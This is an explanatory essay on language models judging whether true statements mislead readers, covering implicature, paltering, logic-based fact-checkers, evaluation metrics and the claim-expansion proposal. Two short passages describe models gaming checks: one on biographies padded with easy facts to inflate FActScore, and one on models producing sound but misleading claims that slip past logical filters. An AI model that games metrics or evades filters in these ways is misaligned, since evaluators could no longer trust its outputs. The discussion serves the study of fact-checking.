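# Language models as judges of whether true statements mislead readers

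## What it means for a true statement to mislead

A statement can be true and still leave readers believing something that the evidence does not support. Some researchers propose that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, should check for this, because the models have learned how people read as well as what follows logically. For example, "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests that the fight led to the decision, which would mislead readers if John had made up his mind a week earlier.

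Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue against fact-checking systems that rely on formal logic. One of their examples is a sentence saying that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her. In logic, "A and B" is true whenever A and B are both true, so the sentence is equivalent to "John decided to break up with Marilyn and had a fight with her." But readers typically assume that the fight came first, and often that it caused the decision. Linguists call this an *implicature*, something a statement conveys in context without saying it or logically entailing it. Because the evidence supports the opposite order, Chan and colleagues count the sentence as misleading even though both facts in it are true.

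In *RCMN*, a study of misleading public messages, Yi (2026) defines *misleadingness* as the gap between the likely reader interpretation and the evidence-warranted interpretation. The first is what readers would typically take a message to mean, including what it suggests. The second is what they would be justified in believing, given the relevant evidence and context. Yi's example is a post with accurate figures for the Supplemental Poverty Measure, a US statistic, under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post suggests that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's raised it. A reader who also knew about the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure would not be justified in concluding this.

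Yi applies the definition to both true and false messages, while Chan and colleagues reserve "misleading" for correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. If nobody knew when John made his decision, the sentence would still give readers a belief about the order of events that no evidence supports, even if that belief happened to be right.

US criminal law can treat misleading statements differently from false ones. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation contacted a man named Thompson about a debt that it put at $219,000. Thompson disputed the figure and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000, which was the amount of one of his loans. Prosecutors won a conviction over the remark, but the Supreme Court unanimously vacated the judgment against him. According to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the justices held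 that a ban on knowingly making "any false statement" does not cover statements that mislead without being false.

### Lying, paltering and half-truths

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying, on which a liar makes a statement to someone, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. In a stock example, a man asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary tries to deceive, but on the traditional definition she does not lie, because she believes what she says. Some philosophers disagree and call it lying whenever a speaker knowingly implies something false.

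A speaker can also mislead by accident. Steffi, thinking of the philosopher David Lewis, mentions Friday's talk on "Lewis and the Christians" to Paul, who expects it to be about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would call this misleading but not deception, which they take to be intentional. Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, adds a point from the philosopher Jennifer Saul that "mislead" is a success word, meaning that a speaker has misled someone only if that person ends up with a false belief. A lie, in contrast, is still a lie if nobody believes it. A model that checks texts before anyone reads them can therefore only judge whether a statement is likely to mislead. This depends on what readers will come to believe, so the model doesn't need to know the writer's motives.

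*Paltering* is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) opens with Bill Clinton telling a television interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense was accurate, but many viewers inferred that there had never been one. The paper's other example is a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate. The recruiter could lie by telling the candidate that three other people would do just as well, or deceive her by staying silent when she remarks that there must be plenty of good applicants. A recruiter who palters instead tells her, truthfully, that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews.

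A *half-truth* is an accurate claim that omits something that would change what readers conclude. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), Justice Sotomayor distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. Her example is a child who eats a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. The company in the case had never discussed a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, although a subsidiary stored large amounts of high-sulphur oil. The justices held that silence alone does not breach the rule against misleading investors, because the rule covers only omissions that make a statement misleading. A model that checks texts has the same limit, since it needs a statement to start from.

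Definitions of half-truth differ over intent. *Beware of deception* (2023), a paper on automatically detecting and correcting half-truths, requires that the omission be intentional. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government will supply them. But the claim misleads a householder just as much if the writer didn't know about the free gadgets, and the text gives little evidence of what the writer knew. Yi's approach seems more workable because it defines misleadingness without reference to intent and records a message's apparent intent under a separate label.

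### How readers get beyond the words

The standard account of implicature comes from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975). Grice observed that conversation is normally a joint effort, and that people expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. He called this the cooperative principle and grouped its maxims into four categories. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs, and perhaps no more, though Grice doubted the second part. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

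Hearers assume that the speaker is following these maxims and work out what else the speaker must think for the words to make sense. When a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the reply is relevant only if the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so the passer-by implicates that it may. Readers use the maxim "Be orderly" to make a similar inference about John and Marilyn, since they expect an orderly writer to tell events in the order they happened.

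In an example from Reboul, someone asks whether Peter has finished his homework and is told that he has done some exercises. Literally, "some" is compatible with "all", but a cooperative speaker who knew that Peter had done them all would have said "all", because it is more informative. The hearer therefore concludes either that Peter has not done them all or that the speaker does not know. If the speaker knows that Peter has done every exercise, the hearer has acquired a false belief from a true sentence. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim in this way may be "liable to mislead". Reboul also gives a courtroom example, in which a Mr Bronson was asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts and replied that "the company" had had one for about six months. His reply was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

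Several properties of implicatures affect whether a model could detect them. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, though not in that order". This gives a rough test for telling implicature from entailment, and it often suggests how to fix a misleading text. Some implicatures normally accompany particular words, as "not all" accompanies "some", while others depend entirely on the context. An implicature can also be indeterminate, in which case a model has no single right answer to find. Grice imagines a man saying of a friend who works in a bank that "he hasn't been to prison yet". The remark might imply that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous, and the list of possible explanations may be endless.

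### What a judge has to get right

In AI research, a *judge* is a language model used to assess a text. The user gives it the statement, usually some evidence, and a question, such as whether readers are likely to believe something the evidence does not support. The model replies with a verdict or a score, often with its reasons. To answer well, it must correctly determine what readers will infer, what the evidence supports, whether the difference matters, and how many readers must be misled before the statement counts as misleading.

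What readers infer depends on who they are. The survey *From fact verification to understanding misleadingness* (2026) stresses that different audiences can interpret the same content differently. For example, an accountant and a first-time investor will read a company report differently. A prediction about readers therefore has to name a group. The natural quantity to predict is the *reader inference rate*, the share of that group who draw a given inference, which experimenters can measure by asking people.

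A judge that reads a passage well may still lack the evidence to tell whether it misleads. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a test of whether models can detect fraudulent company reporting, includes passages that mislead investors without being explicitly false in isolation. For example, a company might credit its revenue growth to customer demand when the growth depended on booking sales too early or on offering buyers unusually long payment terms. The passage doesn't reveal these practices, so a judge that saw only the passage could predict exactly what investors would conclude without knowing that they were wrong.

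Many gaps between belief and evidence are harmless. Whether John decided before or after the fight doesn't matter to a neighbour who only wants to know if the couple are still together, but it matters a lot to a friend who is working out whom to blame. Securities law handles this with the concept of a material fact. The rule in *Macquarie* applies when a statement omits a material fact that readers need in order not to be misled. The justices expressly declined to say when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, so the opinion gives a judge a useful concept but no test for applying it.

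The number of readers required is the least settled of the four. Chan and colleagues refer to what readers "typically" infer, and Yi to the "likely" interpretation, but neither gives a figure. Chan and colleagues' wording for the John and Marilyn example suggests that readers can draw different inferences from one sentence at different rates, since they typically infer the order of events but only often infer the cause. If 80% of readers infer the order and 40% the cause, no fact about language settles whether the sentence is misleading about the cause. A regulator of drug advertising might reasonably act if 10% of readers are misled, while a newspaper's corrections desk might wait for a majority. Two judges with identical predictions about readers could return opposite verdicts, so a fair test has to state its threshold.

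### Scoring a judge

Suppose researchers establish by asking readers that 40 of 200 true statements are misleading, and then run a judge on all 200.

| | Readers misled | Readers not misled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the statement | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge passes the statement | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

*Precision* is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of misleading statements that the judge catches, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. A judge can raise its recall by flagging more statements, but this usually lowers its precision. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. Yi reports *Macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores of all the categories with equal weight, so a model cannot score well by handling only the most common category.

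Precision also depends on how rare misleading statements are. If the same judge reviewed 10,000 true statements, 200 of them misleading, it would catch 150 of the misleading ones and wrongly flag 1,225 harmless ones, or one in eight, as before. Its precision would drop to about 11%.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge matches readers. In the table, the judge and the readers agree on 170 of 200 statements, or 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the readers 80% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, from the actual agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance. Chance agreement here is 65%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A judge that never flags anything scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

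*Krippendorff's alpha* uses the same scale and is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can treat a near miss on a graded scale as less serious than a wide one. This makes it suitable for checking the human labels before anyone scores a model against them. Precision and recall require an answer key, and if people reading the same statements reach an alpha close to 0, their labels are too unreliable to serve as one. A high alpha does not show that the labels are correct, since a panel of fact-checkers may agree with one another about what ordinary readers will infer and still be wrong.

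## Why a logically sound conclusion can mislead readers

Many automated fact-checkers test whether a claim follows from verified facts, without trying to predict what readers will believe. Chan and colleagues argue that this test lets misleading claims through, because people often infer things from a sentence that it does not logically imply.

### How neurosymbolic fact-checking works

A *neurosymbolic* fact-checker pairs a language model with a solver, a program that applies formal rules. It checks claims against a *knowledge base*, a store of verified statements. The language model translates a claim into a formula, often in first-order logic, which represents facts as predicates, such as Won(Kondlo, silver medal), and combines them with symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if". The solver then searches for a case in which everything in the knowledge base is true and the claim is false.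 If no such case exists, the claim follows from the knowledge base, and the system marks it as supported. *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026) describes a system that translates the output of language models into first-order logic and then verifies the formulas.

Some systems use logic only to organise the work. *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023) presents one called FOLK. In one example, the claim is that Lubabalo Kondlo won silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, which opened in Beijing in July 2011. The language model splits this into two predicates, one for the medal and one for the opening, and writes a question about each. The system takes the top Google result as the answer. The results confirm the medal but date the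 opening to December 2011. FOLK treats every claim as a conjunction, p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ, so it rejects a claim if any part is false. A language model evaluates the formula, without a solver. FOLK beat four other methods on six of seven tasks. It has no formula for "or" or "if", so only the "and" cases below apply to it directly. It would split the sentence about John and Marilyn into a fight and a decision, find both true, and accept the sentence.

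An inference is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true. A derivable claim therefore cannot be false if the knowledge base contains no errors and the translation is right. This guarantee is attractive because language models are erratic on their own. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) note in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* that the models can answer inconsistently when someone rewords a query without changing its meaning. But the guarantee covers only the truth of the claim, and readers may believe more than the claim says.

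### Five sound conclusions from one premise

Chan and colleagues imagine a knowledge base with a single verified statement, "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" (A), and derive five sentences from it. In the formulas below, ⊢ means "allows one to derive", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ◇ means "possibly", and B is any other statement.

| Formula | Derived sentence | What readers infer | Theory that predicts it |
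|---|---|---|---|
| A ⊢ A ∨ B | Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%. | Tariffs for other European countries may go up. | Mental models |
| A ⊢ A ∧ A | The premise, stated twice and joined by "and". | Tariffs will go up 10% twice in a row. | Grice's maxim of Quantity; conjunction buttressing |
| A ⊢ B → A | If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates do decrease, the tariffs will not go up. | Conditional perfection |
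| A ⊢ ¬A → B | If tariffs for France do not go up 10%, French goods will flood our market. | If the tariffs do go up, French goods will not flood it. | Conditional perfection |
| A ⊢ ◇A | It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | The tariffs may not go up. | Grice's maxim of Quality |

In logic, "A or B" is true whenever at least one of A and B is true, so anyone who knows A can conclude "A or B" for any B. This rule is called disjunction introduction. Chan and colleagues worry that someone will submit such a sentence and a system will verify it, not that the system will invent one.

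Their prediction about readers comes from the theory of mental models, which *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) sets out in detail. On this theory, people understand a sentence by building small models of the situations in which it would be true. For "There is a square or a circle, or both", they build one model with a square, one with a circle, and one with both. They treat each as possible unless they know otherwise, and so conclude that there may be a square. This conclusion does not follow in standard logics of possibility, because the sentence would also be true if there were a circle and a square were impossible. A reader of the tariff sentence will likewise build a model in which other countries' tariffs rise.

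People also tend to reject disjunction introduction when they see it performed. Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe an experiment in which participants would not accept the inference from "Ana read *Don Quixote*" to "Ana read *Don Quixote* or a newspaper". They did tend to accept "*Don Quixote* or a novel", since they knew the book is a novel. Readers of a fact-checked claim have less chance to object, because they see the conclusion without the step that produced it.

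Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, a cooperative writer would not say the same thing twice, so a reader of the repeated sentence looks for something the second half could add, such as a second rise. Readers also tend to take "and" to mean "and then", and often "and therefore", which puts the two rises in sequence. This tendency is called *conjunction buttressing*. If the second rise applied to the already raised rate, tariffs would end up 21% higher instead of 10%. However, *Redundancy across connectives* (Romoli, 2025) discusses how redundant information makes a sentence sound odd, and a reader might take the repetition for an editing mistake.

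John and Marilyn are a better example of conjunction buttressing, in which readers take "and" to mean "and then". A solver that has both facts will derive their conjunction in either order. Readers infer the order of events from word order, but also from what they know about the world. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report that people given "She died and she took the medicine" are likely to accept that she took the medicine and later died, because they know that dead people do not take medicine. A checker that always translated "and" as "and then" would get this sentence wrong.

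The two "if" sentences depend on how logic defines a conditional. A *material conditional*, "if P then Q", is false only when P is true and Q is false. Once the tariff rise is certain, "if B then the tariffs will rise" is true whatever B is, even if B is about interest rates and they have nothing to do with tariffs. A conditional whose if-part is false is also automatically true, which is why the sentence about French goods counts as true. Readers assume the two parts are connected, and they often read "if" as "if and only if", a tendency called *conditional perfection*. For example, a child who hears "If you tidy your room, you can have ice cream" will expect no ice cream if the room stays untidy. An importer who read the interest-rate sentence this way might wait for a rate cut to cancel a tariff rise that will happen anyway.

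People do not always "perfect" a conditional by reading "if" as "if and only if". In a study that Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe, children and adults listed what was possible under the rule "If you wear a white shirt then you wear green trousers". Adults tended to include green trousers without a white shirt, which the "if and only if" reading excludes. Chan and colleagues' statement that people "routinely" perfect conditionals may therefore be too strong for some kinds of conditional.

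In most logics of possibility, whatever is true is also possible, so "the tariffs will rise" implies "it is possible that the tariffs will rise". But readers take "possible" as a sign of doubt. Chan and colleagues attribute this to Grice's maxim of Quality, presumably because a writer who says only "possible" seems to lack the evidence for "will". His maxim of Quantity predicts the same reading, since a writer who knew the tariffs would rise should have said so. In the mental-model theory, "possibly A" presupposes "possibly not A".

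Adding that presupposition as a rule would not repair the checker. If A implies "possibly A", and "possibly A" implies "possibly not A", then A implies "possibly not A", so "it is certainly snowing" would entail "it may not be snowing". The readers' inference is reasonable only if the writer knew only that A was possible, and a formula contains no information about what the writer knew.

### Which inferences lack support

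The "or" case has a weakness because "possible" can mean "not ruled out". A knowledge base that contains only a statement about France does not rule out tariff rises elsewhere. In that sense, it is correct that other European countries' tariffs may go up, as may Japan's. A reader who concluded only this would not believe anything false.

But "or" can express more than one kind of possibility. *Disjunction and possibility* (Mandelkern, 2024) proposes that "p or q" means that at least one is true and that each is possible, and that context determines the kind of possibility. It may be epistemic ("for all I know") or circumstantial (the situation allows it). In one example, ten guests are each bringing a pie. Seven are going to a shop that sells only apple and blackberry, and three to a shop that sells only blackberry and cherry, but the host does not know who is going where. The host can still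 truly say that "exactly seven guests will bring apple or blackberry". For all the host knows, any of the ten might bring either, so the possibility must be circumstantial, and the sentence must be about the seven whose shop sells both.

If readers take the tariff sentence circumstantially, they will conclude that something in the situation could raise other countries' tariffs, such as a proposal under discussion. The premise doesn't support this. Readers probably do take the sentence to mean more than "not ruled out", because the writer chose to mention other European countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016) reports a condition from Grice that explains this reading. To use "A or B" properly, a speaker needs a reasonable argument for it that doesn't include A alone or B alone as a step. For example, the speaker might have seen a leaked memo saying that one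 unnamed European country will face a higher tariff. Readers of the tariff sentence will assume that the writer has such evidence, but the only argument for the sentence is based on France.

Readers can draw a different inference from the same sentence, one that avoids the problem. They expect a writer who knew that France's tariffs were rising to say so, and will therefore conclude that the writer does not know which countries are affected and that France may not be among them. The knowledge base contradicts this. *The elusive oddness of or-introduction* (Cruz, Over and Oaksford, 2017) makes the general point that someone who infers "p or q" from p and then asserts it may wrongly suggest that p could be false. The paper defends disjunction introduction as valid against Johnson-Laird's theory, so researchers who disagree about the logic can agree that the sentence misleads. Chan and colleagues'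 case is therefore sound, but they supported it with the more debatable of the two inferences.

A system could instead accept a claim only if the evidence positively supports every part of it. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe this policy, called the *closed-world assumption*, for scientific claims. Under this policy, the system would reject the inference about other European countries, but it would also reject many honest statements about open questions, such as an early report that a crash had one of two causes.

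The "possible" sentence and the interest-rate sentence do not have this weakness. Readers of the first will think that the tariffs may not rise, and readers of the second will think that a rate cut would stop the increase. Both beliefs conflict with the premise, but a solver would not detect the second conflict. Given that tariffs will rise, the material conditional "if interest rates decrease, the tariffs will not go up" is true exactly when rates do not decrease. The knowledge base contains nothing about interest rates, so the solver could neither prove nor refute the conditional.

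The sentence about French goods may not even be true. Cruz and colleagues hold that the probability of "if p then q" is the probability of q given p, and that the inferences behind both "if" sentences are invalid. In their experiment, 112 people gave the conclusion an average probability of 75% for disjunction introduction, 60% for the pattern behind the interest-rate sentence and 38% for the pattern behind the one about French goods. If the tariff rise is certain, it remains certain given unchanged interest rates, so the interest-rate sentence is still true on their account. But nothing in the premise makes a flood of French goods likely if tariffs don't rise. The fact-checker would pass an unsupported claim because classical logic has no better symbol for "if".

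Logicians developed relevance logics to block these derivations by requiring a connection between the two parts of a conditional. A checker built on a relevance logic could reject both "if" sentences without any model of readers, but it would still derive "France or some other European countries", because relevance logics keep disjunction introduction for the ordinary "or".

### How often such sentences occur

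Chan and colleagues do not report how often such sentences appear in misinformation. They quote three real sentences containing "or", one from a Federal Reserve press conference and two from BBC reports. One BBC sentence says that fire may have spread through a plane and caused an explosion, or that the jet may have caught fire after hitting an object on the ground. This gives readers the correct impression that the cause is unknown. The examples show that "or" is common in news and official statements, but not that anyone uses it to weaken a known fact.

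Readers may also understand "or" in ways that the typology leaves out. Ariel and Mauri (2018) argue that speakers most often use "or" to list options that only point to a broader category they have in mind. If so, some readers might take "France or some other European countries" as a claim about European tariffs in general. That reading would mislead them more seriously than the bare possibility that Chan and colleagues describe.

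Understated certainty and implied causes seem more likely to matter in practice. Someone who writes that human activity "may" be warming the climate says nothing false, but suggests that scientists are still unsure. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2026), in *Integrating causal reasoning into automated fact-checking*, write that erroneous cause-effect relationships are a common reason for rejecting a claim. Their statement does not separate causes that writers assert from causes that readers infer, so it does not show how often readers take "and" to mean "because". It does suggest that the John and Marilyn pattern matters more in practice than a repeated sentence about tariffs.

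Even without these patterns, any true statement that misleads would pass a soundness test once the relevant fact was in the knowledge base, because every statement follows from itself. For example, a witness who was asked about his own Swiss bank accounts answered that his company had had one. A checker whose knowledge base records the company's account will verify that reply in one step. The reply contains no "or" or "if", but it still suggests that he never had an account of his own. According to the typology, logical rules can also produce new misleading sentences from a clear premise.

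### Alternatives to asking a model about readers

Chan and colleagues consider three ways to avoid relying on a language model's sense of how people read. One is to keep the soundness test and add a second criterion. They argue that requiring claims to meet both would reject statements that people reasonably accept. If the knowledge base says that the Fed, the US central bank, may raise interest rates by 0.5%, people will accept that it may also not raise them by that amount, but the solver cannot derive this. If a claim had to meet only one of the two criteria, every sentence in the table would pass, because all five are sound.

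The point about meeting only one criterion is right. The Fed example counts against the soundness test, with or without additions to it, and it is also a problem for the paper's own proposal, *claim expansion*, in which a model lists the inferences readers would draw and a solver checks each one. Suppose the claim is "the Fed may raise interest rates", copied word for word from the knowledge base. The model would list "the Fed may not raise them", the solver would fail to derive it, and the accurate claim would score lower.

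A useful test based on logic alone could flag any claim weaker than something in the knowledge base. "Tariffs for France will go up" entails "tariffs for France may go up", but not the other way round. This test would catch every sentence in the table except the repeated one, which is equivalent to the premise. It would also flag many harmless summaries. Cruz and colleagues point out that "there is tea, therefore there is a hot beverage" is a form of disjunction introduction. A café that advertises hot drinks is making the same kind of weaker claim, but it isn't misleading its customers. To separate harmless claims from misleading ones, a system has to predict how readers will interpret the weaker wording.

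The second alternative is to ignore compound statements, on the grounds that malicious writers prefer simple assertions and do not care about logic. Even if that is how malicious writers behave, the soundness test would still fail, because misleading statements can come from writers who mean no harm, and they can be simple, as Clinton's remark about Lewinsky was. Chan and colleagues give a weaker answer, that language models could learn to produce sound but misleading compounds that get past logical filters. This could happen, but they cite no case of it, and attackers would have reason to do it only if logical filters were widely used.

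The third option is to show users the derivation and let them decide. Chan and colleagues doubt that users would consistently read derivations or spot the problem in them, especially at scale, and add that users who handed the task to a language model would be relying on its judgement again. Their objection is convincing for long proofs. But for the five tariff sentences, the whole derivation is a single premise, and the note "Known: tariffs for France will go up 10%" would correct the reader at once. Showing the strongest relevant fact beside the verdict is easy and would help with understated claims, but it would help a reader of the John and Marilyn sentence only if the knowledge base held the dates.

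### The case for logic-based checking

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Chan and colleagues, but several recent papers defend logical checks or call for more of them. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that a learned judge can offer only probable correctness, and that even strong judges wrongly accept too many answers to meet the paper's threshold of under 1% violations. The paper concerns problems with exact constraints, such as sudoku, where the rules fully determine whether a solution is correct and a symbolic program can therefore certify it. No comparable rules determine what readers will infer from a sentence, so a solver cannot certify that a claim will not mislead them. The argument does support keeping the solver to check whether the claim is true.

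In *LOREFACT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that fact-checkers should use more logic. They observe that most systems break a text into separate facts and verify each one, so a text with correct facts but faulty reasoning may still pass. The sentence about John and Marilyn has a similar defect, but readers supply John's motive themselves, whereas Xie and colleagues are concerned with links in the text's own reasoning.

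A defender of logic could also blame the translation, since a solver with the dates would have rejected "John had a fight with Marilyn and *then* decided to break up with her". Work on translation does not yet offer this. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, describes checking that a formula keeps the meaning of the original as an open challenge. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a method that works out which readings a sentence allows, then uses a solver rather than a language model to judge whether the formula matches one of them. A plain "and" is a good reading of the John and Marilyn sentence, so it would presumably pass. To choose "and then" instead, the translator would have to predict how people will read the sentence in context, which is the same prediction that Chan and colleagues want from a judge, made at an earlier stage.

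### Training models to follow logic

Chan and colleagues argue that developers who want a model to make that prediction should not train it to conform to formal logic, because this could suppress its sensitivity to what people infer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence. The study gave 200 short inferences to four *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and to three models without that training. The reasoning models answered almost perfectly where logic and everyday judgement agree. Where the two differ, they tended to give the logical answer. One accepted that the Eiffel Tower not being in London implies that, if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. The sentence about French goods follows the same pattern, and the reasoning models almost never gave the everyday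 answer to such items.

Models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgement when asked to think step by step, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model. This fits the warning from Chan and colleagues, but reasoning training involves much more than formal logic, and the comparison cannot show which part is responsible. The researchers also decided which answers counted as everyday without polling readers.

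Ozeki and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion follows, whereas a fact-checker would ask whether it misleads readers. A logician can say that "the tariffs may rise" follows from "the tariffs will rise" and still know that readers will take "may" as a sign of doubt. When the researchers told the models to consider plausibility, relevance and common sense, every model's answers moved only part of the way towards everyday judgement.

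## How a language model could check for misleading inferences

The simplest way to use a model as a judge is to ask it whether a statement misleads. In other designs, the model first writes down what readers will infer, or looks for facts that the message leaves out.

### Asking for a direct verdict

To get a direct verdict, the user gives the model a statement, with or without evidence, and the model returns a label. *Beware of deception* describes an early version, a classifier that uses written evidence to label a claim "true", "half-true" or "false".

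*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version without evidence. The prompt gave GPT-4o-mini a news post and asked for 1 if the post was more likely to be fake and 0 otherwise. The model's macro-F1 was 0.56 on English posts and 0.70 on Chinese ones, while random guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better, but they still couldn't compare a post with facts they don't have.

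Yi found a similar limit with stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The five models received each message with a short description of its context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. One message was a post by Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia, saying that credit card debt was above $1 trillion for the first time. The description noted that he was criticising President Biden's economic policies. When the models stated what readers would take from a message, between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference answer. They did much worse at identifying how a message misled, with "not misleading" as one option. Their F1 scores for that option ranged from 0.03 to 0.39, partly because only 63 of the 2,216 messages were harmless. The high match rates do not measure agreement with actual readers, because a language model drafted the reference answers and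 people then checked them.

A model may also judge whether a statement is true rather than whether it misleads. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examines the explanations that a model gave for its verdicts on deceptive texts. The model often called statements truthful because they were logically sound or matched the facts, although its instructions were to judge the speaker's intent. A judge that did this would make the same mistake as a solver, and a user who saw only the label could not notice.

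### Claim expansion

Claim expansion, the proposal from Chan and colleagues, separates the prediction about readers from the check against the evidence. It takes a claim and a knowledge base and has three steps:

1. A language model lists *n* inferences that readers are likely to draw from the claim, especially ones that people find natural but logic does not support. The developer can choose a larger *n* for important claims, or a smaller one to save computing costs.
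2. A solver checks whether each inference follows from the knowledge base.
3. The system scores the claim by the share of inferences that follow. If *k* of them do, the score is *k*/*n*, and a low score suggests that the claim misleads.

Chan and colleagues add that the model could state its confidence in each inference, and the system could then drop inferences below some level of confidence or give them less weight. They report no experiments on this proposal and don't specify how low a score must be before a claim counts as misleading.

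Suppose the knowledge base records that John was unhappy with his relationship, decided on 1 May to break up with Marilyn, and had a fight with her on 8 May. The claim is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her", and the model lists the five inferences below. The last column gives invented rates at which readers draw each inference.

| Inference | Follows from the knowledge base? | Readers who draw it |
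|---|---|---|
| John had a fight with Marilyn. | Yes | 100% |
| John decided to break up with her. | Yes | 100% |
| John was unhappy with the relationship. | Yes | 80% |
| The fight came before the decision. | No | 80% |
| The fight led to the decision. | No | 40% |

Three of the five inferences follow, so the claim scores 0.6. Suppose the model also lists "John had a fight with someone", "Someone had a fight with Marilyn", "John decided to break up with someone", "Someone decided to break up with Marilyn" and "Somebody had a fight". All five follow, so the score rises to 0.8, even though the sentence is the same and misleads just as many readers. If the model had listed only the two inferences that don't follow, about the order and the cause, the score would have been 0.

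### How much the list matters

Systems that split a text into small claims and report the share they can verify already have this problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained a model to write biographies full of obvious facts. These scored 83% on FActScore, a measure of this kind, while ordinary biographies from the same model before that training scored 54%. A model trained to repeat easy facts scored 78%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that scores for the same set of biographies also changed with the method of splitting.

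*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) describes the tested method most similar to claim expansion. People hired for the study read political claims alongside the fact-checkers' reasoning and wrote yes-or-no questions that bear on whether each claim is true. One claim was that Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. One of the questions was whether this was improper insider trading, which the claim implies but does not state, and the fact-checkers' answer was no.

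Chen and colleagues then scored 50 claims by the share of questions with the answer "yes", and converted the scores to the six ratings of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, from "pants on fire" to "true". The results differed from PolitiFact's ratings by about one rating on average. Macro-F1 was 0.30, against 0.16 for random guessing, and rose to 0.46 after a researcher removed irrelevant questions. They also noted that the method gives every question equal weight, however important it is. Claim expansion would have both weaknesses, and it would also lack human question-writers. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to write the questions from the claim alone, it recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. Yi's results suggest that current models are much better than that older one at identifying what a message implies, but Yi's models had to give only one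 main interpretation, whereas claim expansion needs a balanced list.

Existing methods for cleaning up such lists can remove the misleading inferences that the check is meant to find. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends deleting any item that the original claim does not support. For John and Marilyn, this would delete the order and the cause, because the sentence doesn't logically imply either. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a scoring guide that gives no credit for trivial items such as "1998 exists", which would help against padding. The guide also checks that the list covers every fact in the sentence. Claim expansion has no equivalent check, because the sentence does not contain the inferences that readers add.

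CORE, the method of Jiang and colleagues, never keeps two items if one entails the other, and it can give more weight to surprising items. It cut the score of the padded biographies from 83% to 36%, while the score of ordinary biographies fell only from 54% to 50%. But CORE could also remove the misleading inferences that the check is meant to find. "The fight came before the decision" entails that there was a fight and a decision, so CORE could not keep it alongside the first two inferences in the table. With equal weights, CORE keeps as many items as it can, so it would keep the three true inferences, drop the two misleading ones and give the claim a perfect score. Weighting by surprise might bring the misleading ones back, but not always.

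### Weighting by reader inference rate

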